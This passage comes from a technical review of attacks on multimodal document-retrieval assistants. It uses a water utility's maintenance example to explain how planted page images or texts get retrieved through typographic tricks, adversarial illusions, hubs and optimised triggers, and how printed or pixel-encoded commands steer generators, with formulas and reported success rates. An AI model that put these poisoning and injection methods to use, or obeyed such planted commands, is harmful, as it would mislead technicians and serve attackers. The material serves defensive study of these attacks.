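Georgiou's system shortens the search by averaging each page's patch vectors into one, running the approximate search on the averages, and computing MaxSim only for the best candidates, which in his example are 100 pages out of 100,000. In such a system, MaxSim can move the torque page up only if the page first ranks high enough by its average to be a candidate. In the worked example, the torque page ranked behind the general page by that measure.

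### Page images compared with extracted text

Two comparisons in 2024 provided early support for searching page images. *ColPali* introduced ViDoRe, a benchmark of ten page-search tasks, and compared its new retriever with text pipelines in which a strong commercial model captioned the figures and tables. The scores below are nDCG@5.

| Method | Average on the first ViDoRe |
|---|---|
| Text with OCR of tables and figures | 66.1 |
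| Text with captions of tables and figures | 67.0 |
| One vector per page, SigLIP without further training | 51.4 |
| One vector per page, from a vision-language model | 58.8 |
| Many vectors per page, ColPali | 81.3 |

Both single-vector methods did worse than text, so images alone didn't bring the improvement. The researchers had trained ColPali partly on data from the same sources as some of the tests, which could have raised its scores. But when they retrained it on a separate dataset, its average score fell by only 2.2 points.

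Yu and colleagues compared complete systems by counting correct answers. Using page images for both retrieval and generation gave 40% higher accuracy than their text pipeline when a small open model wrote the answers, and 20% higher with GPT-4o. These are relative gains, so a 20% improvement would raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. Errors accumulate in the text pipeline because a table that the OCR program garbles is harder both to find and to read.

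The first ViDoRe soon became too easy, and *DistilVDR* (2026) notes that the best models now score above 90 on it. This is partly because, for half of the tasks, a model generated the questions from the page that contained the answer, so their wording often resembled the page's. *ViDoRe Benchmark V2* (2025) points out that real users rarely phrase their questions that way and often need information from several pages. For the second version, people wrote questions from a description of the document without seeing its pages.

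*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) introduces the current version of the benchmark, which has 26,000 pages and 3,099 human-checked questions. It is an unusually good guide to the water company's problem because one of its subjects is industrial maintenance. Scores here are nDCG@10, which counts only the first ten results.

The model Jina-v4 can search either extracted text or page images, which allows a fairly direct comparison. It scored 50.4 with text and 57.6 with images. The difference was larger on the maintenance documents, where it scored 38.4 with text and 50.4 with images. Late interaction also helped in this benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter model from Nomic scored 49.0 with one vector per page, and its late-interaction counterpart scored 57.4.

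Newer single-vector models have closed much of that gap. In Li and colleagues' own tests on ViDoRe V3, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 with one vector per page, above Nomic's late-interaction model at 57.6 and 2.6 points below the best late-interaction model in the comparison. An operator with millions of pages might reasonably accept the lower score for an index that is a small fraction of the size.

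Loison and colleagues also compared formats for the retrieved pages given to the generator. To exclude questions that models could answer from general knowledge, they separately examined hard questions, which none of six models could answer without documents. Given the same retrieved pages, Gemini 3 Pro answered 51.7% of the hard questions correctly from extracted text and 54.5% from page images. Combining five page images with five text pages from a separate search gave 54.7%. Accuracy rose to 64.7% with images of exactly the right pages, so better retrieval would help more than changing the format.

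Page images therefore have a modest advantage in generation, but they make answers harder to check. When Loison and colleagues asked two models to mark the areas of the page that supported their answers, the overlap with human markings was 0.089 and 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people marking the same page reached about 0.60. A technician who gets the answer "85 newton metres" couldn't rely on the assistant to show which table cell the number came from.

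### Reranking

A reranker is a slower model that rescores the pages that the retriever has already found. The retriever compares vectors made in advance, whereas the reranker processes the query and one candidate page together. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *miniReranker*, describe the usual method. A vision-language model receives both and has to answer whether the page is relevant. The relevance score comes from the numbers that the model assigns to the two possible next words:

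s(q, d) = σ(z_yes − z_no), with σ as in SigLIP's loss

If "yes" gets 2 and "no" gets 0, the score is about 0.88. The method depends on processing the query and the candidate together. When Fan and colleagues stopped information from passing between them inside the model, its accuracy fell from 61.5 to 5.5.

Li and colleagues reranked the first 100 results of their smaller embedding model on ViDoRe V3. The ranking score rose from 52.9 to 60.8 with a reranker of 2 billion parameters, and to 66.7 with one of 8 billion, well above the 59.0 that their large embedding model reaches without a reranker.

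Loison and colleagues found that Jina's visual reranker barely improved their image search. It raised the average score from 57.6 to 57.8 and made results worse on four of the ten collections. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same reranker raised a weaker ranking from 52.9 to 57.8. The two averages may not cover the same collections, but the matching final scores suggest that the final ranking depends mostly on the reranker once the right pages are among its candidates. The reranker added little to Loison and colleagues' search because that search was already about as good as the reranker.

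Text rerankers are currently stronger. In Loison and colleagues' tests, one raised the text search score from 50.4 to 63.6, higher than every image-based system they tried. Averaged over the eight public collections, text search with that reranker scores 63.8. The best image retriever in Abdallah and colleagues' comparison, Nemotron ColEmbed with 8 billion parameters, scores 63.5 on the same collections without a reranker. So searching extracted text can still find pages about as well as searching images, and systems that combine text search with page images are likely to remain common.

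The drawback is computing time, since the reranker has to process every candidate for every query. Fan and colleagues reduced this time by placing the page before the question in the model's input, so the system can process each page once and reuse the result for later questions. Together with other shortcuts, this cut the time for reranking 100 images to less than 15% of the original, while keeping about 96% of the accuracy across their tests.

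A visual reranker scores the page image again for relevance before the generator receives it, but it does not check whether the torque value is correct. The reranker is itself a vision-language model, so an instruction in the image reaches it too.

### What each component receives

A filter can only detect what it receives, and the pipelines give different material to each component. In the table below, a "text filter" is a program that checks incoming text for suspicious instructions.

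| Pipeline | Text filter | Retriever | Reranker, if there is one | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | Extracted text | Extracted text or its vector | Extracted text | Extracted text, pixels or both |
| Captions | Caption | Caption or its vector | Caption or pixels | Pixels, caption or both |
| One vector per page | Nothing, unless the operator also runs OCR | One vector | Pixels | Pixels |
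| Many vectors per page | Nothing, unless the operator also runs OCR | One vector per patch | Pixels | Pixels, or extracted text in Georgiou's system |

The caption pipeline can give an operator false confidence because it contains text that a filter can check. Suppose a line at the bottom of the supplier's bulletin tells the assistant to recommend the supplier's spare parts. The captioning model describes the page as "Service bulletin with a table of bolt torques for the P-40", which is accurate and passes the text filter. The retriever matches the caption to the technician's question, the application follows the link, and the generator receives the whole page, including the line that no filter has examined. This attack requires only an ordinary caption that omits the line, though an attacker who can also tamper with captions has more options.

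Searching both text and images creates a similar gap. Loison and colleagues' combined setup runs two separate searches and doesn't remove duplicates, so it can return the same page twice, once as text and once as an image. If a filter drops the text copy because of a suspicious line, the image copy can still get through. An operator would have to link the two copies and remove both.

The retriever and the generator may receive the same page at different resolutions. Priya and colleagues saved their pages at 300 dots per inch, which gives an A4 page about 8.7 million pixels, while ColPali works with about 200,000. If an application searches with ColPali and then sends the generator the stored file, small print that was too blurred for the retriever to read may be legible to the generator.

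Running OCR on every incoming page and filtering the result would catch some injected instructions, provided that the OCR program transcribes them correctly. It would miss an optimised pattern that contains no letters. Georgiou's system gives the generator the extracted text of the best-matching regions, so a filter could check exactly the characters the generator receives. The generator loses whatever the page's layout and pictures would have contributed, which in Loison and colleagues' test was 2.8 percentage points on hard questions.

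## How a planted image gets retrieved

A retriever returns the k items that score highest for a question, so a planted image must be among them. An attacker can achieve this with a page about the question's subject, printed words that match the question, or small pixel changes that move the image's embedding towards those of chosen questions. The first two methods take no technical skill, but the third requires access to the target system's embedding model or a closely related one.

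### Relevant pages

In the maintenance example, the supplier's bulletin outranks the manual page even though its pixels are not unusual. Its title, table and part names match the question about P-40 casing bolts, as they would in a legitimate bulletin.

An attacker can more easily get a planted image retrieved for subjects that the knowledge base barely covers, because fewer pages compete with it. If the company has one manual with one torque page for the pump, a relevant bulletin will almost certainly be among the top five results. If the company has kept 20 editions of the manual, each with a nearly identical table, the bulletin has to outrank at least 16 of them to reach the top five.

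This route remains possible even though Chang and colleagues found that ordinary queries never retrieve untuned malicious text. An attacker's message on its own, such as an order to run a program, has little in common with users' questions, but a bulletin with one added sentence is still mostly about pump bolts. Liang and colleagues planted plausible pictures without access to any part of the system, and even their weakest retriever returned them for about two-thirds of the queries in one large collection.

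### Printed words

CLIP is easy to mislead because it can read text in images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons, the small computing units of a network, in CLIP's image encoder. Some respond to one subject in several forms. For example, one neuron responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". The encoder therefore represents a written word partly with the same numbers as the thing it names.

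This makes CLIP vulnerable to what the researchers call a typographic attack. Goh and colleagues show a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written across it eight times, which CLIP classified as an iPod with 95.5% probability and as a meerkat with 0.2%. Handwriting also works. The Decoder describes an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note that CLIP recognised as an iPod. OpenAI, which announced the research, pointed out that such an attack needs only pen and paper. In another example, dollar signs on a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank, an error OpenAI traced to a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

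A search ranks many images against one query, whereas these classification tests rank several labels against one image, so the meerkat picture would have to outrank real photographs of iPods. The words may also have changed the similarities only slightly. If CLIP calculated those probabilities at a temperature of 0.01, the lowest its developers allowed in training, a difference in similarity of about 0.06 would produce a ratio of 95.5 to 0.2.

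Later embedding models read text in images much better than CLIP, so printed words probably affect their rankings more. In the earlier late-interaction example, a general page on pump maintenance scored 0.6 for "casing" and 0.6 for "torque", a total of 1.2. If someone printed both words in one patch of that page, and the patch scored 0.9 and 0.8, the page's total would rise to 1.7, the same as the correct page's.

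Repeating the question doesn't guarantee a high rank. Chang and colleagues say that in text search it brings only modest gains and fails to get malicious text retrieved from realistic collections. Genuine documents also match the query, and the rest of the malicious text probably moves its embedding away from the subject.

### Moving an image towards one text

An attacker can also alter an image so that it looks almost unchanged but its embedding is close to that of a text the attacker has chosen. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) call the result an adversarial illusion.

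With full access to the embedding model, the method minimises

loss = 1 − cos( f(x + δ), g(y) )

where x is the original image, δ is the change to its pixels, y is the chosen text, and f and g are the image and text encoders. A program calculates how each pixel affects the loss, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. A fixed limit on each change keeps the picture looking the same. An image 224 pixels wide and high has about 150,000 colour values, so changes that are individually too small to notice can together move the embedding a long way.

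The researchers paired 100 photographs with randomly chosen labels and tried to align each photograph with its new label. They used ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that extend CLIP to sound. The table shows average cosine similarities.

| Image and label | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and its correct label | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Photograph and a random label, before the change | 0.09 | 0.07 |
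| The same photograph and random label, after the change | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The altered images were much closer to their false labels in embedding space than genuine photographs are to their true ones. Contrastive training allows this because it only requires a genuine image-label pair to be more similar than mismatched pairs.

In a classification test, both models gave every altered image the label the attacker had chosen. The study's retrieval test used sound instead of pictures. With ImageBind, 99% of altered recordings matched the attacker's caption best, while only 13% of genuine recordings matched their own caption best. An altered image with a similarity of 0.96 to the attacker's text would very probably rank first in a search for that exact text. Its rank for a differently worded question would depend on how close the two wordings are in the embedding space.

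Attackers don't always need the exact model. Illusions made on one model worked in 88% to 100% of cases on a model with a related architecture, but in at most 1% on the others. Images optimised on two versions of CLIP at once fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases and AudioCLIP in 90%. Each of those models extends one of the two versions, so these results don't show that the attack works on unrelated models. The researchers also attacked Amazon's Titan embedding model, whose design is secret, by starting from such images and refining them with repeated queries to Titan. This worked for 42% of 50 images in a classification test.

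JPEG compression removes much of the added pattern. It cut the success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP, although attacks that accounted for the compression succeeded again. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) instead use a generative model to recreate the image several times, then combine the results. They report that this reduces the success of illusions on ImageBind to near zero.

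### One image for thousands of queries

A hub is an item in a collection of embeddings that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, including some with unrelated content, whereas an illusion is close to one text. Hubs occur naturally when embeddings have many dimensions.

For example, the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles to each other, so every pair has a similarity of 0. The embedding (1, 1, 1) points between them and has a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each, so it is the nearest neighbour of all three without matching any of them closely. In two dimensions, a large collection would be so crowded that most items would have a neighbour closer than the central one. Hundreds of dimensions have room for thousands of items that are nearly at right angles to each other, so an item near their centre can be the nearest neighbour of many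 of them.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, showed that an attacker can turn any chosen image into a hub. They first find the centre of a sample of n queries by scaling the query embeddings to length 1 and averaging them:

c = (1/n) × Σᵢ g(qᵢ) / ‖g(qᵢ)‖

The attacker then slightly changes the image's pixels, as for an illusion, until its embedding is as close as possible to c. An advertisement changed this way still looks like the same advertisement.

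The main test used a collection of 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, with their 25,000 captions, five per photograph, as queries. Zhang and colleagues made each hub from 100 random captions. With ImageBind, a hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the most frequently retrieved ordinary photograph. The share of captions for which a correct photograph ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with a correct photograph in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. An application that passes on only the top result would therefore usually give the generator the hub alone, while one that passes on ten results would usually include a correct photograph as well.

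The similarities in ImageBind explain why one image can outrank so many correct ones. Two captions have an average similarity of 0.219. For a large set of embeddings of length 1, the average similarity to the centre is the square root of the average similarity between pairs, here about 0.47. (The average similarity to the centre equals the length of the average embedding, and the square of that length equals the average dot product over all pairs.) Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. Their altered image came close to the centre, with an average similarity of 0.392 to the captions. Genuine photographs average only 0.311 with their own captions, because of the modality gap. The altered image therefore usually ranks above the correct photograph, even though it doesn't depict what any caption describes well.

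When the query is an image, a hub has to outrank closer matches, because photographs of similar things have similar embeddings. In a collection of 200 bird photographs searched with other bird photographs, ImageBind ranked the hub first for only 5.5% of queries. It ranked the hub in the top ten for 87.7%, though ten results are 5% of such a small collection.

An image that appears for every search is easy to notice, so an attacker might prefer one that appears only for searches on a chosen subject. Zhang and colleagues made such hubs in two ways. Hubs built from captions that share a word ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing it and ranked in the top ten for at most 0.7% of unrelated captions. Hubs built from clusters of captions with similar meanings ranked first for all captions in their cluster, but also for 8.6% of other captions. For the water company, a cluster might be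 all the ways technicians ask about pump bolts.

The attacker needs to know roughly what the queries will be. When Zhang and colleagues built general hubs from the captions of a video collection instead of MSCOCO captions, the hubs ranked first for 35.8% of MSCOCO queries. Hubs built from descriptions of sounds ranked first for 10.6%, and those built from the bird collection's queries for 4.8%. Hubs aimed at one cluster remained much more effective, at 71.6% to 96.7%.

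The hubs also depend on the attacker knowing the model. The researchers tested hubs on each of four models in turn, building them on the other three. The hubs ranked first for about 77% of queries on ImageBind and 76% on the version of CLIP from which it was developed, because each was tested with hubs built partly on the other. On the remaining two models, they ranked first for at most 0.2%. When the attacker could only submit images to the target model and read the scores, the hubs ranked first for between 0.7% and 5.0% of queries.

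One defence stores a set of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that ranks high for too many of them. It reduced the share of queries for which the general hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero. Hubs aimed at queries on one subject still ranked first for 95.3% of their targets, because the stored set contains few queries on any one subject.

### A page image that must also change the answer

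Hubs and illusions address only the retrieval condition. Shereen and colleagues tried to make a single page image rank high and also change what the generator writes. Their method minimises a joint loss:

L = λ_R × L_R + λ_G × L_G

L_R = Σ S(other query, image) − Σ S(target query, image)

L_G = Σ CE(target query, attacker's answer) + Σ CE(other query, correct answer)

S is the similarity between a query and the planted image. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the generator assigns to an answer when the planted image is in its context. A probability of 0.5 gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. The weights λ_R and λ_G set the balance between retrieval and generation.

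Suppose the attacker's only target is the torque question, and the sample contains two other questions. The bulletin starts with a similarity of 0.30 to the torque question and 0.20 and 0.10 to the others, so L_R = (0.20 + 0.10) − 0.30 = 0. If changes to the pixels raise the first similarity to 0.60 and leave the others alone, L_R falls to −0.30. The generation loss is lower when the generator answers "85 newton metres" to the torque question and answers the other questions correctly.

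Every pixel change affects both parts of the loss. A change that improves the image's ranking may weaken its effect on the answer, so the procedure has to balance the two.

The researchers used two page collections. One has 1,000 pages on artificial intelligence and 100 queries, each with one correct page. The other has 1,538 pages from sustainability reports in the restaurant industry and 52 queries with about 2.5 correct pages each. They tested three embedding models:

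- CLIP, in a large version with 0.4 billion parameters
- ColPali, with 3 billion parameters and late interaction
- GME, with 2.2 billion parameters and one vector per page

They combined each of these with three small generators, SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The retriever normally passed only the top-ranked page to the generator. They repeated the attack from five different starting images for each combination.

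The table shows how often the planted page ranked first when the attacker had full access to both models. The ranges cover the three generators, which affect the ranking because the joint loss adapts each image to one of them.

| Target | Collection | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | AI pages | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| One query | Restaurant reports | 100% | 100% | 100% |
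| Two unrelated queries, with different answers | AI pages | 100% | 50–60% | 40–50% |
| Five similar queries, with one answer | AI pages | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| Every query | AI pages | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |
| Every query | Restaurant reports | 71–73% | 4–5% | 0% |

With only five starting images, a rate of 40% for one query means two successes, so the differences between 40%, 60% and 80% are uncertain. The difference between one query and every query is much clearer.

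For a single query, the planted page did better among the restaurant reports than among the AI pages, probably because the genuine restaurant pages were easier to outrank. Before any attack, ColPali ranked a correct page first for 67% of queries about the AI pages but only 48% of those about the restaurant reports, even though the reports had more correct pages per query.

An image planted for one query never ranked high enough to appear for unrelated queries among the AI pages. With ColPali and GME, targeting five similar queries was harder than targeting two unrelated ones, even though similar queries are close together. However, a 50% rate for two queries could mean that the image was always retrieved for one and never for the other.

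To measure the effect on answers, Shereen and colleagues gave the generator only the planted image and used a separate text embedding model to measure how similar its answer was to the attacker's. A similarity of 1 means the generator wrote the attacker's answer word for word. The score is an average similarity, not a success rate, so multiplying it by the retrieval rate doesn't give an end-to-end result.

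In the one-query test on AI pages, images made for CLIP or GME led to answers with a similarity of 0.89 to 1.00 to the attacker's false answer, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for images made for ColPali. Failed attacks scored around 0.47 because a false answer to a question resembles the true one, so 0.55 is a weak effect. In the restaurant reports, the ColPali images always ranked first, but the average similarity was 0.40 to 0.46. Making these images rank first apparently made them less effective at changing the answer.

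The image meant for every query had the simpler purpose of making the generator refuse to answer. When GME was the retriever, generators that received the image reproduced the refusal almost perfectly, with similarities of 0.98 to 1.00 across both collections. But GME never ranked the image first, so the attack failed at retrieval.

### Why newer retrievers resisted the universal image

Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the modality gap. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, CLIP's queries form a cluster separate from the page images, and an attacker can place one image near the whole cluster. ColPali's and GME's queries and pages are mixed together. No single position is close to all the queries, and each query usually has its correct page nearby.

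This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' measurements on photographs, where a hub succeeded because genuine pairs were so far apart. But plotting high-dimensional embeddings in two dimensions can distort distances, and the models differ in other ways. CLIP was much worse at finding the right page even before any attack, ranking a correct one first for only 21% of the AI queries, so its correct pages were easier to outrank.

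Late interaction explains part of ColPali's resistance. When the researchers replaced the maximum in MaxSim with an average over all patches, the universal image's first-place rate rose from 0% to 25%. Under MaxSim, the image needs a patch that matches each word of each possible question well, while under averaging it only needs to be moderately similar to everything. Late interaction can't be the whole explanation, because GME also resisted the universal image, and it uses a single vector and ordinary cosine similarity.

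### Attackers without access to the models

The paper's descriptions of its black-box results conflict. In one passage, it calls black-box attacks on a single query ineffective, while its conclusion calls them successful. The measured rates differ greatly between methods. For the AI pages and one target query, the results were:

| Method | First with CLIP | First with ColPali | First with GME | Similarity to attacker's answer |
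|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised only on other models | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 0.47 |
| Optimised on several models, including the targets | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0.47–0.81 |
| Made by Gemini 2.5 Flash on request | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0.40–0.55 |
| Made by GPT-5 on request | 40% | 20% | 40% | about 0.6–0.9 |

Optimised images didn't transfer at all to models outside the set they were optimised on. Zhang and colleagues' hubs transferred well only between closely related models, and the three embedding models here have little in common. Using a larger set of models helped only when it included the target model, and even then the image never ranked first with GME.

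Retrieval also depended on the attacker having the right embedding model, while generation depended on having the right generator. With the right embedding model but the wrong generator, the image ranked first in 76% of cases on average, but the answer similarity was only 0.45, no better than a failed attack. With the right generator but the wrong embedding model, the similarity was 0.85, but the image never ranked first.

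The researchers made the Gemini and GPT-5 images without optimisation, by asking for a picture that would rank high for the question and lead to a particular answer. Gemini's images ranked first as often as the optimised ones with CLIP, and more often with GME, but they barely influenced the generators. GPT-5's images ranked first less often but changed the answers more. Shereen and colleagues attribute both effects to legible text in the pictures, which embedding models and generators can read. This is some of the most direct evidence that printed words help an image rank well in page search, although the pictures contained more than words and the researchers didn't test the words separately from the rest of the image.

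The published request to the image generators includes the names of the page collection, the embedding model and the generator, which a true black-box attacker would not know. This probably didn't help much, since an image generator has no obvious way to tailor pixels to a model from its name. The attacker still needs to know the question. The images ranked first in only 1% of cases for a group of five similar queries, but in 48% for two unrelated queries with different answers, close to the 40% to 60% that optimised images achieved with ColPali and GME. A single image requested for every query never ranked in the top five.

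In the water company's case, a supplier is therefore more likely to get an image retrieved by asking an image generator for a bulletin about P-40 casing bolts than by optimising an image for the wrong embedding model.

### More results, paraphrased questions and a judge

Shereen and colleagues tested three defences against attackers with full access. One was to pass five pages to the generator instead of one. With CLIP and SmolVLM, the similarity to the attacker's answer fell from 1.00 to −0.05 for the one-query attack and from 0.93 to −0.02 for the universal attack. The planted page was usually still among the five, but the other four pages disrupted its effect. Many real systems pass on several pages, so results with a single page may overstate the danger. (The same table gives the universal attack on ColPali a similarity of 0.98 with one retrieved page. This conflicts with the finding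 that ColPali never ranked the image first and is probably an error.)

Another defence used a language model to rephrase each question. CLIP still ranked the one-query image first every time and the universal image first for 93% to 96% of queries. GME ranked the one-query image first in 80% of cases, within its earlier range, but ColPali's rate fell to 20%. The paper states that the effect on answers remained the same, but its table shows some large drops. For example, with CLIP and InternVL3, similarity to the attacker's answer fell from 1.00 to 0.59.

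The last defence used a vision-language model to judge whether the answer and the page were each relevant to the question, and whether the answer agreed with the page. On each of these three checks, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 passed at most 3% of attacked cases on average. SmolVLM was a much weaker judge, rating the planted page as relevant in 63% of one-query attacks and 49% of universal ones. The published scores cover only attacks, so they don't show how many correct answers the judges would have rejected.

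Attacks adapted to a larger k or to a particular judge regained much of their effect in some configurations.

A judge of this kind offers little protection from a forged bulletin. All three checks would pass, because the answer "85 newton metres" is relevant to the torque question, the bulletin is about the right bolts, and the answer agrees with the table printed on it.

### When the planted item is text

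Chang and colleagues' method for text shows how much easier retrieval becomes when an attacker targets one query and can use the target's embedding model. They divide a malicious text into two parts. The attack fragment contains the instruction or false claim, and the trigger fragment in front of it has the sole purpose of raising the retrieval score. For a query q and an attack fragment D, the method looks for a short trigger x that makes

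f(x) = cos( E(q), E(x followed by D) )

as large as possible, where E is the embedding model. Finding a trigger that is certain to reach the top k is computationally intractable when the attacker can't see the competing documents, so the method settles for a good one. It generates random triggers, sends the resulting texts to the embedding model, and shifts later guesses towards the tokens in the highest-scoring triggers.

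A single planted text was retrieved nearly 100% of the time across 11 text collections and eight embedding models. With OpenAI's embedding models, the attack cost as little as 21 cents per target query. In another test, a user asked an email assistant made up of several GPT-4o-based agents to summarize emails on a common topic. A single planted email led the assistant to send out secret login keys in about 80% of trials.

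Repeated queries to the embedding model also worked well for adversarial illusions, which have one target text. They reached success rates of 98% on ImageBind and 100% on AudioCLIP in classification tests. The same approach produced only weak universal images, or hubs, because a hub has to outrank the right answer to thousands of different queries. Planting a text or a picture is therefore easier for a supplier who can guess the technician's question.

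Chang and colleagues also tested image queries against planted text, as when a technician photographs a broken valve to find written service notes. They used only 20 query images, so even 20 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. The test also provides little evidence about planted pictures, because the attacker can change the planted text but not the user's image.

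## Whether a model obeys instructions in a retrieved image

Suppose the retriever returns the supplier's bulletin, and the foot of the page contains an instruction for the assistant to recommend the supplier's spare parts. In published tests, generators follow commands in page images less often than the same commands in text, but the rate for images still ranges from 0% to nearly 80%, depending on the model and the requested action.

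For most systems, commands written as readable text in an image are a more serious threat than pixel patterns optimised to carry commands, because those patterns have rarely worked on models other than the ones they were made for.

### Commands in optimised pixel patterns

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, attacked LLaVA and PandaGPT, two early open vision-language models. Printing a command on the picture didn't work on either. With full access to the models, the researchers instead looked for a pixel change δ that minimises

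loss = CE( M(q, x + δ), y )

Here x is the original image, q is a question the user might plausibly ask, M is the model, y is the text the attacker wants the model to write, and CE is the cross-entropy.

One altered picture made PandaGPT write a phishing message, and another made LLaVA begin its answer with an instruction to itself. Because chat systems feed earlier answers back into the model, LLaVA followed that instruction for the rest of the conversation while still describing the picture correctly. But the user could see the instruction in the first answer, and the paper gives examples without success rates.

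In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested such attacks on a larger LLaVA model. With limits on how far each pixel could change, their images made the model write an exact sentence in up to 100% of trials, leak the user's input through an email command in up to 96%, and override its safety training in up to 92%. Planting a false belief was harder, working for 85% of test questions when the attacker could change the image freely but for 10% or less under the tighter limits. The images also worked with user requests that the researchers had not used to make them, so an attacker wouldn't need to predict the technician's exact wording.

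But the attacker must optimise the image for the model that will read it. Images made for LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, and vice versa. An image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded in 99.8% of trials on LLaVA, 80.6% on InstructBLIP and none on BLIP-2.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) extended the test to more than 40 open models, using jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. Images optimised against one model had little or no effect on others, even those that shared its image encoder or language model. Transfer partly succeeded between successive versions of one model in training, and between models that differed only slightly in their training data.

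Text jailbreaks do transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) attributes this difference from image attacks to where each attack acts. Different models receive the same words, but each has its own internal representation of an image, so a pattern fitted to one model has little effect on another. For the water company, pixel patterns are therefore a risk mainly if it runs a downloadable generator and the attacker knows which one.

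Two recent attacks on commercial models do not contradict this, because they change what a picture appears to show and do not involve a hidden command. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), altering pictures reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%. Bailey and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2023, when earlier attacks on perceived content already transferred to other models but their own hidden instructions did not.

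### Commands printed in photographs

Models that read text in images well can respond to a command printed in ordinary letters, with no optimisation. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025) added commands to photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, now an old model. Twelve conspicuous commands to write a fixed string succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials. When they blended the words into the background to hide them from people, the best configuration reached 64%.

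These figures probably overstate the risk to a document assistant, even one built on GPT-4-turbo. The photograph was the model's only input, whereas in the maintenance assistant the printed command would compete with a system prompt and the technician's question.

### The same command as text and as a page image

Liu and colleagues included that competition. They took 191 English sources, mostly research papers and other documents, each with a question that the source answers. They inserted a command into each source and gave the source to six models, once as text and once as page images, keeping the question, evidence and command the same. The system prompt told the models to treat the source as untrusted.

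The command asked for one of three operations:

- **Append:** answer the question, then add a short marker on a new line.
- **Format:** put the marker and the answer on one line in a prescribed layout.
- **Replace:** give a fixed phrase instead of the answer.

The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model carried out the command.

| Model | Append, text | Append, image | Format, text | Format, image | Replace, text | Replace, image |
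|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 71.7 | 11.4 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 97.9 | 59.8 | 30.6 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 | 4.5 | 61.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 | 0.6 | 89.3 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

Every rate is lower for images than for text, but the size of the difference varies greatly. Haiku 5.5 rarely followed the commands even as text, so its zeros for images are weak evidence about the effect of putting commands in images. GPT-5-nano also scored zero for images on two operations, but it had followed those commands in more than 70% of text trials.

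Whether a model obeys an instruction in an image depends as much on the operation requested as on the model. In Liu and colleagues' tests with page images, Qwen looked fairly safe when told to append text, but when told to replace its answer, it did so in 78% of trials. Gemini followed about half of the append and format commands in images and almost none of the replacement commands.

Appending is the closest of the three to the supplier's advertisement. The technician would still get the correct torque value of 45 newton metres, followed by a recommendation to buy the supplier's parts, so checking the value would not reveal the attack.

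On the 46 sources for which Qwen answered perfectly from both versions, it appended the marker in 72.4% of text trials and only 3.4% of image trials. Poor reading of the page as a whole therefore doesn't explain the lower rates.

All six models are their developers' small or inexpensive versions, so the results may not apply to the largest models. The commands were also harmless, and a model might be more reluctant to follow a printed order to send someone a password.

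### What raises or lowers the rate

Some of the low image rates depend on how the command appeared on the page. In the main test, the command was inside the source's text, and Qwen appended the requested text exactly in 5% of image trials. When Liu and colleagues put the command on its own page and made it refer to the question, the rate was 51% to 59%.

The researchers varied these and other features separately on 90 of the sources:

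- **Type size and resolution:** Larger type and more pixels each raised Qwen's rate of answer replacement by more than 25 percentage points. Coarse images gave some protection but also made its ordinary answers worse.
- **Wording:** Commands that repeated the user's question succeeded 18 to 30 points more often than generic ones.
- **Placement:** Among commands that also quoted the evidence, those farther from that evidence on the page worked better in images.
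- **Repetition:** A second copy raised image success by about 24 points for formatting but changed little for appending.

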